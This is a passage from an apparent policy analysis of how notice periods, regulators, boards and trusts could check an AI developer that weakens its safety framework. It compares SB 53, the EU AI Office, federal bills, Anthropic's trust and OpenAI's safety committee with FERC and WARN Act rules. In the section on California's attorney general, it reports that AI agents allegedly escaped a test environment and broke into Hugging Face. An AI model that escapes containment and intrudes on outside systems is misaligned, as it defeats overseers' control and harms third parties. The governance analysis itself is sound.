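A utility changing a wholesale electricity rate usually has to file the new rate with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission 60 days before it takes effect. The Federal Power Act requires rates to be "just and reasonable", and a utility seeking an increase has to prove that the increase meets this standard. The commission can suspend the new rate for up to five months while it investigates.

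Suppose a utility files a rate increase on March 1, 2027. It could normally start charging the new rate on April 30, but the commission could suspend the increase until as late as September 30. If the commission hasn't decided by then, the utility can start charging the new rate, but the commission can require it to track the extra money and refund customers with interest if the increase turns out to be too high.

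The commission often suspends a rate for just one day, which is enough to make the rate subject to refund. In those cases, the delay barely helps customers, and their protection comes almost entirely from the commission's power to order refunds.

Refunds suit electricity bills because the harm is an amount of money and the utility knows whom it charged. They would also suit some AI policy changes, such as a change to a promise to spend a certain amount on safety research. They would be useless if a developer had released the weights of a dangerous model in the meantime.

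In 2014 the commissioners split 2–2 over the results of a New England auction that set payments to power plants. Because they couldn't agree on an order, the results took effect automatically. Opponents sued, but in 2016 the court said it had nothing to review because the commission had not decided anything. Congress fixed this in 2018 by letting people challenge a rate that takes effect through a deadlock. Any reviewing body with an even number of members, or with vacancies, could have the same problem.

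### Sixty days' notice of a layoff

The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 (the WARN Act) is the strongest case for a waiting period without a veto. It generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. The Act explicitly bars federal courts from using it to forbid the closing or layoff, but a worker who doesn't get the notice can sue for up to 60 days of back pay and benefits.

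The notice is useful even though the plant still closes. Workers can look for another job while still being paid, put off buying a car, or sign up for retraining. State officials can send help before hundreds of people lose their wages on the same day.

It is harder to tell whether notice leaves workers better off. Comparisons between American workers who got notice and those who didn't are unreliable, because employers who warn their staff may differ in other ways. Sweden offers a better test, since many workers there become entitled to longer notice at age 55. *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency* (2025), by Jonas Cederlöf, Peter Fredriksson, Arash Nekoei and David Seim, uses this age limit and finds that workers with longer notice spent less time out of work and got better-paid new jobs, probably because they could search while still employed. Workers under notice also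 put in less effort, so employers bore part of the cost.

The study covers Swedish workers in their fifties, who differ from typical American factory workers, and Swedish notice periods can be much longer than the WARN Act's 60 days. The study supports the idea that notice helps people prepare, but it doesn't show how much the WARN Act helps.

Employers often ignore the American rule. In *The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2003), the GAO estimated that employers had given notice in only about a third of the closings and layoffs that seemed to require it. The Labor Department doesn't enforce the Act, so workers have to sue on their own. Even a waiting period meant only to give people time to prepare needs someone to enforce it.

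### What a wait can do without a veto

The table compares the five laws using the same conditions as for merger review.

| Change | Notice before | Power to get information | Standard | Remedy in time | Staff and will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an inspector general | Required, but Trump skipped it | President owes Congress reasons | None for whether the reasons are good enough | None once the president has given notice | Senators asked for reasons and got no response |
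| Arms sale | Yes, unless the president declares an emergency | Committees can question the State Department | None; members vote as they like | A new law, usually over a veto | Depends on who controls Congress |
| New chemical since 2016 | Yes | EPA can demand tests | Unreasonable risk | No production before a finding | Too few staff, so reviews run late |
| Electricity rate | Yes | Commission can hold hearings | Just and reasonable | Suspension and refunds | Commissioners can deadlock |
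| Mass layoff | Yes, but employers often ignore it | Basic facts in the notice | None for the layoff itself | Back pay afterwards | Workers have to sue |

A waiting period without a veto is most useful to people who can protect themselves. A laid-off worker can find another job without the employer's permission. Similarly, a hospital that relied on an AI model could use a month's notice of a weaker safety policy to switch suppliers or tighten its own checks, and a government agency could prepare for more cyberattacks. The notice would help less with some dangers, because nobody can prepare for an engineered pandemic in a month.

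A waiting period can also strengthen the bargaining position of people who already have another kind of power. Members of Congress got Stinger missiles removed from a sale they couldn't quite block, because they had votes and the administration needed their cooperation on other things. A developer's largest customers or most valuable researchers might be in a similar position, and thirty days would give them time to organize.

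A waiting period can't stop somebody who is determined to go ahead and can bear the criticism. It is also easy to ignore or bypass. Trump ignored the notice rule for inspectors general, administrations of both parties used the emergency exception for arms sales, and employers seem to skip most of the required layoff notices. In each case the affected people had little to gain from enforcing the wait afterwards, because a court could at best award them money or order the same few weeks' wait again.

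The rival claim from the start, that delay and publicity alone provide much of the protection, is partly right, because they can provide some, mainly for people who can prepare or who already have influence. But none of these laws is a good example of delay alone regularly stopping harmful changes. If lawmakers want a waiting period for AI safety policies to do that, the better model is the chemicals law as it has stood since 2016, which makes the company wait until someone has made a decision.

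## Governments and regulators that could act before a weaker AI safety policy takes effect

Since 2016, a company with a new chemical has had to wait for an EPA decision before manufacturing it. No American authority appears to have a similar power over AI safety policies. In December 2026, a frontier developer could adopt a weaker policy and start following it the next day, and California law would give it about a month to publish the change. The European Union has stronger powers, but they mostly concern the models a company sells, regardless of its policy.

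An authority with power over the policy text could reject a change and hold the company to the old wording, while one with power over the model could forbid a training run or a release. Merger agencies don't have to choose between the two, because the closing is both what companies report and what causes the harm.

The power to block changes to a safety policy doesn't help with a danger that the old policy never mentioned. The power to block a model's release may be used too late if nobody noticed that the company had dropped the test that would have revealed the danger. A developer would probably fear the power over releases more, since blocking a release is more certain to cost it money.

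### California's 30 days start with the change

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days (California Business and Professions Code, section 22757.12). Unlike the merger waiting period, this is a deadline for publishing, and the developer doesn't have to wait before making the change.

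Two companies that notify regulators of a merger on March 1, 2027 can't close it until April 1. An AI developer that loosens its safety framework on March 1 may be able to rely on the new wording that day, although the public first reads it on March 31. By then the developer could be four weeks into a training run that the old wording would have stopped.

It's unclear whether the law allows this. The developer must publish its framework and comply with it, but the section doesn't specify which version applies when a new one has been adopted but not yet published. The attorney general could argue that the old version applies until the developer publishes the new one. The developer could reply that a 30-day deadline for publishing changes would make little sense if they had no effect before publication. Even if the attorney general is right, the developer can avoid the problem by publishing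 the new version and starting the training run the same day.

The developer also first judges whether a change is "material", a word the section doesn't define. Nobody has to accept its justification. It can black out parts of the document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the kind of information it removed and keeps the full version for five years.

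### Why a duty to follow the policy doesn't protect the policy

Suppose the invented company finds in May, with its safeguards unfinished, that its model could help someone build a biological weapon. It trains for another week before changing its policy from "we will pause training" to "we will consider pausing training". California could seek a penalty for training during that week, but not for training after the change.

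The penalty is small in any case. The clause that Kodama and Chen quote bases it on the severity of the violation, not on how many days it lasts. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, about the smallest that the rule covers, the $1 million maximum is 0.2% of that revenue. The company would pay even less if it rewrote its promise instead of breaking it, whereas KKR couldn't rewrite the HSR Act to make its merger filings complete.

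The duty may also affect how companies write their frameworks. If a company risks a fine for breaking a specific promise but not for making a vague one, a careful lawyer will recommend the vague one. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the developer sets danger thresholds and applies safeguards, but a company can cover all ten without promising much.

The law is still useful. Without it, a company could leave a promise on its website and quietly ignore it. Now that ignoring the promise is a violation, a company that no longer wants to keep it has a reason to say so publicly. Customers, employees and legislators can then respond, though they may not find out until after the company has acted.

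SB 53 also lets the attorney general challenge a dishonest justification for weakening a policy. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company would violate this rule if it claimed that a change made no difference to the risk when its own staff had concluded the opposite. But the violation would be the false explanation, so an honest company could lawfully make the same change.

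A more promising route is through one of the ten topics a framework must cover, which is how the developer revisits and updates it. If a developer wrote there that it would publish any loosening 30 days before it took effect, that procedure would become part of the framework, and SB 53 would require the developer to follow it. A company could therefore give itself a legally enforceable waiting period without new legislation. It could later delete the procedure, but if the procedure also covered its own deletion, the company would have to wait 30 days to do so. Because the maximum penalty is $1 million, this would mainly restrain companies that care about being caught breaking the law.

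Legislators could go further by changing "within 30 days" to "at least 30 days before". The attorney general would then get notice before the change, but would still have no ground for objecting to it. This requirement would resemble the notice that Congress is supposed to get before a president removes an inspector general.

### What the attorney general can find out

Under SB 53, large developers already send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of internal risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the steps they took to follow their framework. They can publish these on the day of the release, which leaves no time for a review beforehand. Developers don't have to mention planned changes to their framework in any of these reports.

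An employee could give an earlier warning. According to Kodama and Chen, the law protects California staff responsible for assessing or managing risk if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the Act. But a planned loosening of a safety policy usually isn't a violation. An employee might also find it hard to show that adding the word "consider" to a policy creates a specific danger, and could reasonably decide to keep quiet.

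The attorney general can also issue subpoenas, but a current case suggests how much weaker these are than a second request. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the allegation that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

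A company that responds slowly to a second request in merger review delays its own deal, but an AI developer that responds slowly to a subpoena can keep training and releasing models in the meantime. The state would get better answers if the developer couldn't use its new policy until it had supplied the subpoenaed documents.

Bonta's lawsuit may still matter more for future policy changes than anything in SB 53. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he calls risky. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem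 every major AI lab has identified.

If the judge ordered OpenAI to keep certain safeguards, the company couldn't remove them by editing its Preparedness Framework. It would have to ask the court. The state would then have a real blocking authority over some loosenings, but only for one company and only after winning or settling a case. (Bonta and his counterpart in Delaware also have undertakings from OpenAI, which mainly concern how its board governs the company.)

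The Unfair Competition Law also lets a judge forbid a practice that a company has proposed but not begun. In principle, Bonta could use it against a weaker safety policy that a developer had announced but not yet adopted. He would have to show that the change was unlawful, unfair or deceptive, and the developer would point out that companies are expected to modify their frameworks under SB 53. He would also need to learn of the change before it took effect. He sued OpenAI almost four months after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which was a much more dramatic event than a change to a policy's wording.

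### What California may add

California's Government Operations Agency recommended much stronger powers in a November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the summary in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the agency proposed that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards. Independent organizations would test models during training, development and deployment. The state would also be able to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and to order a shutdown in an emergency.

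Baseline standards would protect against some weakened policies without anyone having to review the changes. If the state required a pause when safeguards were missing, the hypothetical company would have to pause even if it deleted its promise to do so. It could still drop any promise that went beyond the baseline, so the protection would depend on how demanding the standards were.

The shutdown power has attracted more attention, but it is poorly suited to policy changes. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. Their order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that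 removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

This reverses the position in a merger case, where the agency has to go to a judge before the companies complete the deal. It would let the state act quickly in a crisis, but a new sentence in a policy is almost never evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The evidence might arrive months later, after the company had trained a model under the weaker rule. A shutdown order would then do little good if the company had also published the model's weights.

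Other recommendations in the report would help a reviewer. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a cut in the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A sudden rise in that figure might reveal a change in practice that the published framework didn't mention.

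None of this is law. Governor Gavin Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). He planned an executive order for the following week so that state agencies could start preparing, but such an order can't give them powers over developers that the legislature hasn't granted.

The legislature was due to meet for about two hours on December 7 and then adjourn until January 4, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office on January 4. He has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification and "real shutdown authority", so California may well have a stronger law in 2027.

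In September, Newsom had already signed SB 813, which sets up a process for writing AI safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyzes the bill as it stood in July. That version called for a seven-member commission by July 2027, including the attorney general or a deputy. The commission would publish a minimum standard for measuring compliance with state law and an advanced standard for measuring whether a system goes substantially beyond it.

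The minimum standard could be circular, because state law on safety frameworks mostly requires a large developer to follow the one it wrote. An auditor applying that standard might therefore find a developer fully compliant the day after it loosened its policy. The advanced standard would be a better test because it would cover matters such as whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. But the July version created no liability solely for failing to meet one of the commission's standards.

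### New York and Illinois

Kodama and Chen describe New York's RAISE Act as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The extra detail should help outsiders notice when a company loosens its policy, because specific promises are easier to compare than vague ones, but it doesn't make the policy any harder to loosen.

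Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor could discover that a company had stopped running a test its framework still required. But if auditors check only whether the company followed its framework, a weaker framework makes the audit easier to pass. An audit before the framework changes would be more useful if the auditor also had to report what the new wording would permit.

In its blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes the same general complaint about the state laws. It says that three states have laws on safety frameworks, but that these laws don't guarantee that a framework is adequate and that developers can still revise their commitments "at will". ARI is promoting its own plan for a federal law, but the wording of SB 53 supports its criticism, at least for California.

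Having several states involved may still help, because one attorney general may sue when another doesn't, as in the Paramount merger. But another state with the same law would have the same problem with a company that changes its policy first and acts afterwards.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Developers can't change this requirement. If a company weakened its safety framework and then failed to control such a risk, it would be breaking the Act even if it followed the new framework exactly.

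The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

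Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories that change the text of their framework must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. They must also explain in a changelog how and why they changed it. If a developer confirmed a weaker framework on Monday, March 1, 2027, the AI Office would have it by March 8, about three weeks before California's deadline for publication.

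That is quick, but the notice comes after the decision, and the company doesn't have to wait for a reply. The AI Office might spend March asking for test results and April discussing them with the company, which could continue training throughout. The same Commission has to clear a notified merger before the companies can close it, but with AI models it has to find a problem and act.

External evaluation gives regulators a little time before a new model's release. According to Kodama and Chen, the code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before it is released. If a developer followed this recommendation after changing its framework and finishing a model on March 1, it would release the model on March 29 at the earliest. By then, the AI Office would have had the new framework for three weeks. But this is only a recommendation, and companies don't need an external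 evaluator for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

If European regulators restricted a model or had it withdrawn from the European market, that alone wouldn't stop the company from training it in California or using it internally there. A large developer might still change its plans to avoid losing European customers, especially if it didn't want to maintain a separate model for them.

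Meta didn't sign the code, so the five-day deadline doesn't apply to it. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies that didn't sign explain how their own measures compare with the code's. It also warns that they may get more requests for information, including about changes to their models, and for access to those models.

The AI Office comes closer than the other authorities considered here to meeting the five conditions. Its main weakness is the order of events. By December its enforcement powers were only four months old, so it is too early to tell whether it would use them against a company that had weakened its policy but not yet caused harm.

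### The federal government

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that created a review of up to 30 days before a model's release. The HSR Act's waiting period is also 30 days, but companies can decline to take part in the model review. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* notes that an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The final order bars officials from using the review to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

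The review covers models that could pose significant cybersecurity risks. A company that volunteers gives the government early access to its model, but it doesn't have to submit a revised safety policy or explain why it changed the policy. If the company loosened its rules on biological weapons, the review might not cover that risk.

A voluntary review can still pressure a company. Tyler Saltsman, who runs the AI security company EdgeRunner AI, told TechTarget that voluntary schemes often become a market expectation, particularly for companies that serve government agencies. A developer that wants federal contracts may not feel entirely free to refuse. As with arms sales, the 30 days could matter because the government has another source of influence.

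ARI makes a much stronger claim, that the administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is true, the federal government can already block model releases in practice, despite the wording of its own order.

However, ARI names no model, date or official to support its claim. Companies may have held models back after private conversations with the government, and outsiders might never hear about it. A company could also have delayed a model for its own reasons while officials were looking at it. The claim needs at least one documented case before anyone relies on it. Even with such a case, unspecified criteria would be a serious defect, because neither the developer nor a judge could tell what the government objected to.

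Congress is considering a more formal measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. That daily maximum is 20 times SB 53's maximum for a violation.

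The bill would do little about a company weakening its safety policy, because the department could act only after an incident. It also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it.

The revenue test could leave another gap. The company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If "system" means a particular model, a new one would be exempt, even though a weaker policy would matter most when the model is released. The gap would be smaller if the term covered a whole product such as ChatGPT.

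Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, matters here mainly because it could limit what states can do. As introduced, it would keep them from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, incident reports and outside audits. A California rule requiring 30 days' notice of a weaker policy would probably be a new obligation on risk transparency. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June draft that would have overridden state rules for three years.

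One of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published a summary on November 19 that says the bill would instead preserve state laws that protect people more. That would allow a state waiting period, but as of November 26 nobody had published matching bill text. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't pass these bills by then, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

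Some support for a federal veto comes from inside the industry. The California committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes a June essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Models that failed high safety standards could not be released, or would have to be withdrawn. A regulator with this power over models could ignore most rewording of a company's policy, provided its own tests were good enough to find what the company had stopped looking for.

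### A federal floor that could only rise

ARI's blueprint deals with loosening more directly than any of these bills. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for every developer's framework and review them on a fixed cycle. The standards could change as safety science improved, but could never reduce the public's margin of safety from one cycle to the next. The plan covers companies that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

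Suppose the regulator requires companies to test for biological risks every six months, and one developer promises to test every three. That developer could change its promise to every six months, but not to every nine. If the regulator raised the minimum to every four months, every company would have to test at least that often. To go back to six, the regulator would have to show that some advance, such as a better test, kept the public at least as safe.

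The plan prevents developers from weakening their commitments below the minimum, but lets them change anything above it. The developer in the example halved how often it tests and still met the minimum. ARI's claim that the plan resolves the problem of developers revising their commitments at will is therefore too strong.

The regulator would draw on the companies' published commitments when it set the next minimum. That could discourage a developer from promising more than the law requires, because the promise might become permanent. But it might encourage a developer that wants its competitors to follow the same rules, since publishing a stronger measure could lead the government to impose it on them. Which effect would be larger probably depends on how far ahead the developer thinks it is.

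Under the blueprint, examiners would ask separately whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough, two questions that SB 53 combines. Private organizations could eventually help answer the first question, but the government would always decide the second. A company that weakened its promises to pass the first test could still fail the second.

ARI also says that if there is a dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should halt further development or deployment until the dispute is resolved. This would work much like a second request, because the developer would lose time by stalling. It would also give a regulator enormous leverage, so the law would need to say who can start a dispute and how soon a court has to hear it.

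In an emergency, senior officials could immediately stop training, internal use or a release. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would also end if the judge took too long to rule. The public would therefore bear the risk of a slow court, as it bore the risk of a slow EPA under the old chemicals law. That is easier to defend here, because the government would have stopped the company before proving anything.

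The whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Like California's proposals, it has no legal force.

Outside these jurisdictions, Australia announced an AI regulator in November 2026. It could be a useful reviewer if it receives power over policy changes or models, but the announcement alone doesn't grant that power.

The table applies the five conditions to a developer that wants to weaken its policy.

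| Authority and status in December 2026 | What it can act on | Notice before the change | Power to get information | Standard | Remedy in time | Staff and will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Breaches of the company's own text | No; publication within 30 days afterwards | Subpoenas and regular risk summaries | Mostly the company's own framework | Penalty afterwards, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general has sued OpenAI, on wider grounds |
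| California, November report (proposal) | Minimum standards and models | Not the main aim | Independent testers with access to models | State baseline; imminent catastrophe for a shutdown | Immediate shutdown, but only in an emergency | New governor supports it |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Similar to California | Similar to California | Incident reports within 72 hours | More detailed company framework | Similar to California | Too early to judge |
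| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Company frameworks | Audits alone don't provide it | Audits | An audit of compliance would use the company's framework | Audits alone can't stop a change | Too early to judge |
| EU AI Office (enforcing since August 2, 2026) | Systemic risk and models on the EU market | No; signatories send updates within five business days afterwards | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risk | Can restrict or withdraw a model, but the company needn't wait | Too early to judge |
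| Federal review order (in force, voluntary) | Access to models before release | Of a release, if the company volunteers | What the company agrees to share | Cybersecurity risk | None under the order | ARI claims informal blocking but gives no example |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Systems already offered to others | No | Incident reports within 15 days | A covered incident | Slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Depends on Congress and Homeland Security |
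| ARI's federal floor (proposal) | Company frameworks, training and models | Companies file frameworks with the regulator | Government examiners | Minimum that can't fall below the last cycle's | Halt during disputes; 72-hour emergency orders | Would need dedicated funding and hiring powers |

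## Boards, trustees, auditors and others who could act

No American regulator has to approve a weaker AI safety policy. At Anthropic, the board of directors must, so it hears about a proposed change before it takes effect and can refuse it. But the directors also run the company they are supposed to restrain. Auditors, customers and investors are more independent, but most of them can only complain or leave.

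### Who approves a change at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record what changed.

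The board can block a weaker policy, but the trust can only give its opinion. The policy sets no minimum time for consulting the trust. If the board approved a weaker text on March 1, 2027, Anthropic could publish it and rely on it that day. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that Anthropic can change the policy's contents "at any time" (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He is right about the timing, although the board has to approve the change.

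Publication on the first day is still up to 30 days earlier than SB 53 requires. But California may not be able to enforce this promise. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says that separate documents address legal requirements that go further, including some in SB 53. If only those documents count as its framework under SB 53, a waiting period in the Responsible Scaling Policy would not be legally binding. To make it binding, Anthropic would have to add it to those documents too, and a reviewer would have to check both the policy and those documents for changes that weaken them.

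The reviewer might also be busier than the small number of developers suggests. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, two of them 27 days after the previous one. Most of the revisions were minor, but a reviewer with 30 days for each would sometimes have received a new version before finishing the last.

The trust has a veto in one situation. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Usually the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. But if their case for going ahead relies heavily on Anthropic adding little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

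It is unclear who decides when that rule applies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes the rule as covering decisions based partly on such an argument, but the policy's wording is narrower and requires the argument to play "a major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, so an employee would probably decide whether the trustees get their veto.

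In April 2026 the trust gained two more powers, to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But all of these powers are in the policy, and the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy. An amendment that loosens the policy could therefore also remove the trust's veto.

### What the trust could do in 30 days

The trust has stronger power over directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned stock market listing, the trust can generally elect and remove the "Class T" directors, who will hold a majority of the authorized board seats. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, the trust can't dismiss the chief executive. The directors it elects could, however.

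Suppose the board has seven seats, four of them Class T, and votes 5–2 for a weaker policy, with two Class T directors in favor. To reverse the result, the trust would have to replace both. As the only holder of its class of stock, it could probably do this by signing a document instead of calling a meeting. It would take longer to find two people who could oversee a company with an expected value of $1.5 trillion and were willing to join during the dispute. Thirty days would be tight but seems possible if the trustees kept a list of candidates.

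Under the current rules, the weaker policy could already be in force while the trustees reviewed it. Any new directors they appointed could restore the old text but couldn't undo training done in the meantime. A 30-day wait would help the trust more than it would help most outsiders, because the trust's power to appoint directors is strong but takes time to use.

The directors know that the trust can replace them, so its advice should carry more weight than an ordinary advisory panel's. But replacing directors is drastic, and trustees might hesitate to do it over one sentence in a policy.

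The founders would be another obstacle. Just before the listing is complete, Anthropic will issue a special share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust might be able to resist impatient investors but not a weaker safety policy that both the founders and the employees wanted.

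Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. That doesn't disqualify him, but trustees without a technical background would depend more on Anthropic's briefings or on outside reviewers.

If the trustees argued against a change and lost, they could still object publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. An objection published there could come many months after the change.

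### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed proposed changes to the framework and made a recommendation. The company's leadership then decided, and the board could reverse the decision.

OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee that can stop the release of a new product, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in October. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's business. That month the business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit.

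In November, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the committee can halt new AI systems it finds dangerous, or take time to resolve ambiguities. By this account, its power doesn't depend on the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI changed "we will pause" to "we will consider pausing", the committee could still stop a release that the new wording allowed. It is less clear whether it could stop training or internal testing. This matters because the Hugging Face attack involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

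The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He attends the corporation's board meetings and receives all the safety and security information its directors get. He should therefore learn more than a regulator would, and learn it sooner.

His independence is partly a condition of the restructuring. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the corporation's board. The deadline passed in October 2026. Two is low because the nonprofit's other directors can sit on both boards and so supervise themselves.

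In 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The committee's power is hard to rely on because nobody has seen it used, although the committee could have acted privately.

OpenAI made other promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware so that they wouldn't oppose the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records California's terms. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had urged both officials to block the original plan, counts 20 concessions across the two states. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), is that the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about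 safety and security.

On paper, this is stricter than the rule for Anthropic's directors, who have to balance profit against their mission and the people the company affects. But a director could still argue that falling behind a less careful competitor would harm OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its own policy to explain why it won't promise a pause that applies regardless of what others do.

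According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, the concession most like premerger notification requires the nonprofit to give the attorneys general "21 days advance notice" of any restriction of its governance rights, so that they can review the change before it happens. The article also lists regular meetings with both offices. Delaware's announcement refers more broadly to "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance".

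If OpenAI gave notice on March 1, 2027 of a plan to take away the safety committee's power to halt releases, the plan could not lawfully go ahead until about March 22. In those three weeks, the attorneys general could compare the plan with OpenAI's promises and go to court, which both have reserved the right to do. Not For Private Gain quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, as saying her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

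The 21-day notice rule protects the committee but probably not the Preparedness Framework, because rewording a safety policy doesn't restrict the nonprofit's rights. The attorneys general might therefore not hear about a loosened framework in time to challenge it, even if they had grounds to do so under the rule that directors may consider only the mission. Adding framework changes to the 21-day rule would fix this. It would require OpenAI's agreement but not legislation, so it may be the easiest improvement available.

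The table applies the five conditions to a weaker safety policy at each company.

| Condition | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's safety committee | Attorneys general, under OpenAI's promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the change | Yes | Yes, but with no minimum time | Chair gets directors' safety information | Only if the change restricts the nonprofit's rights |
| Power to get information | Can question management | Briefings and outside reviews | Chair attends board meetings | Regular meetings |
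| Standard | Balance profit, mission and people affected | None for policy changes | Danger of the system | Mission only, for safety decisions |
| Remedy in time | Can refuse the change | Can replace directors, perhaps too late | Can halt a release | Can ask a court |
| Staff and will | Chief executive and president are directors | No known refusal | No known halt | California has sued OpenAI over other conduct |

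### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have weaker internal checks, at least on paper. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sent plans for handling dangerous models to internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council. The council is part of the company's management, though it may well be willing to refuse a bad plan.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can remove directors who oppose him. xAI belongs to SpaceX, whose recent stock market listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Anthropic's founders will also have a majority of the general votes, but those votes won't elect most of the board.

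None of these three developers is known to need the consent of anyone outside management before it weakens its framework.

### Evaluators, auditors and certifiers

Outsiders differ in whether they can stop a change, publicize it or walk away.

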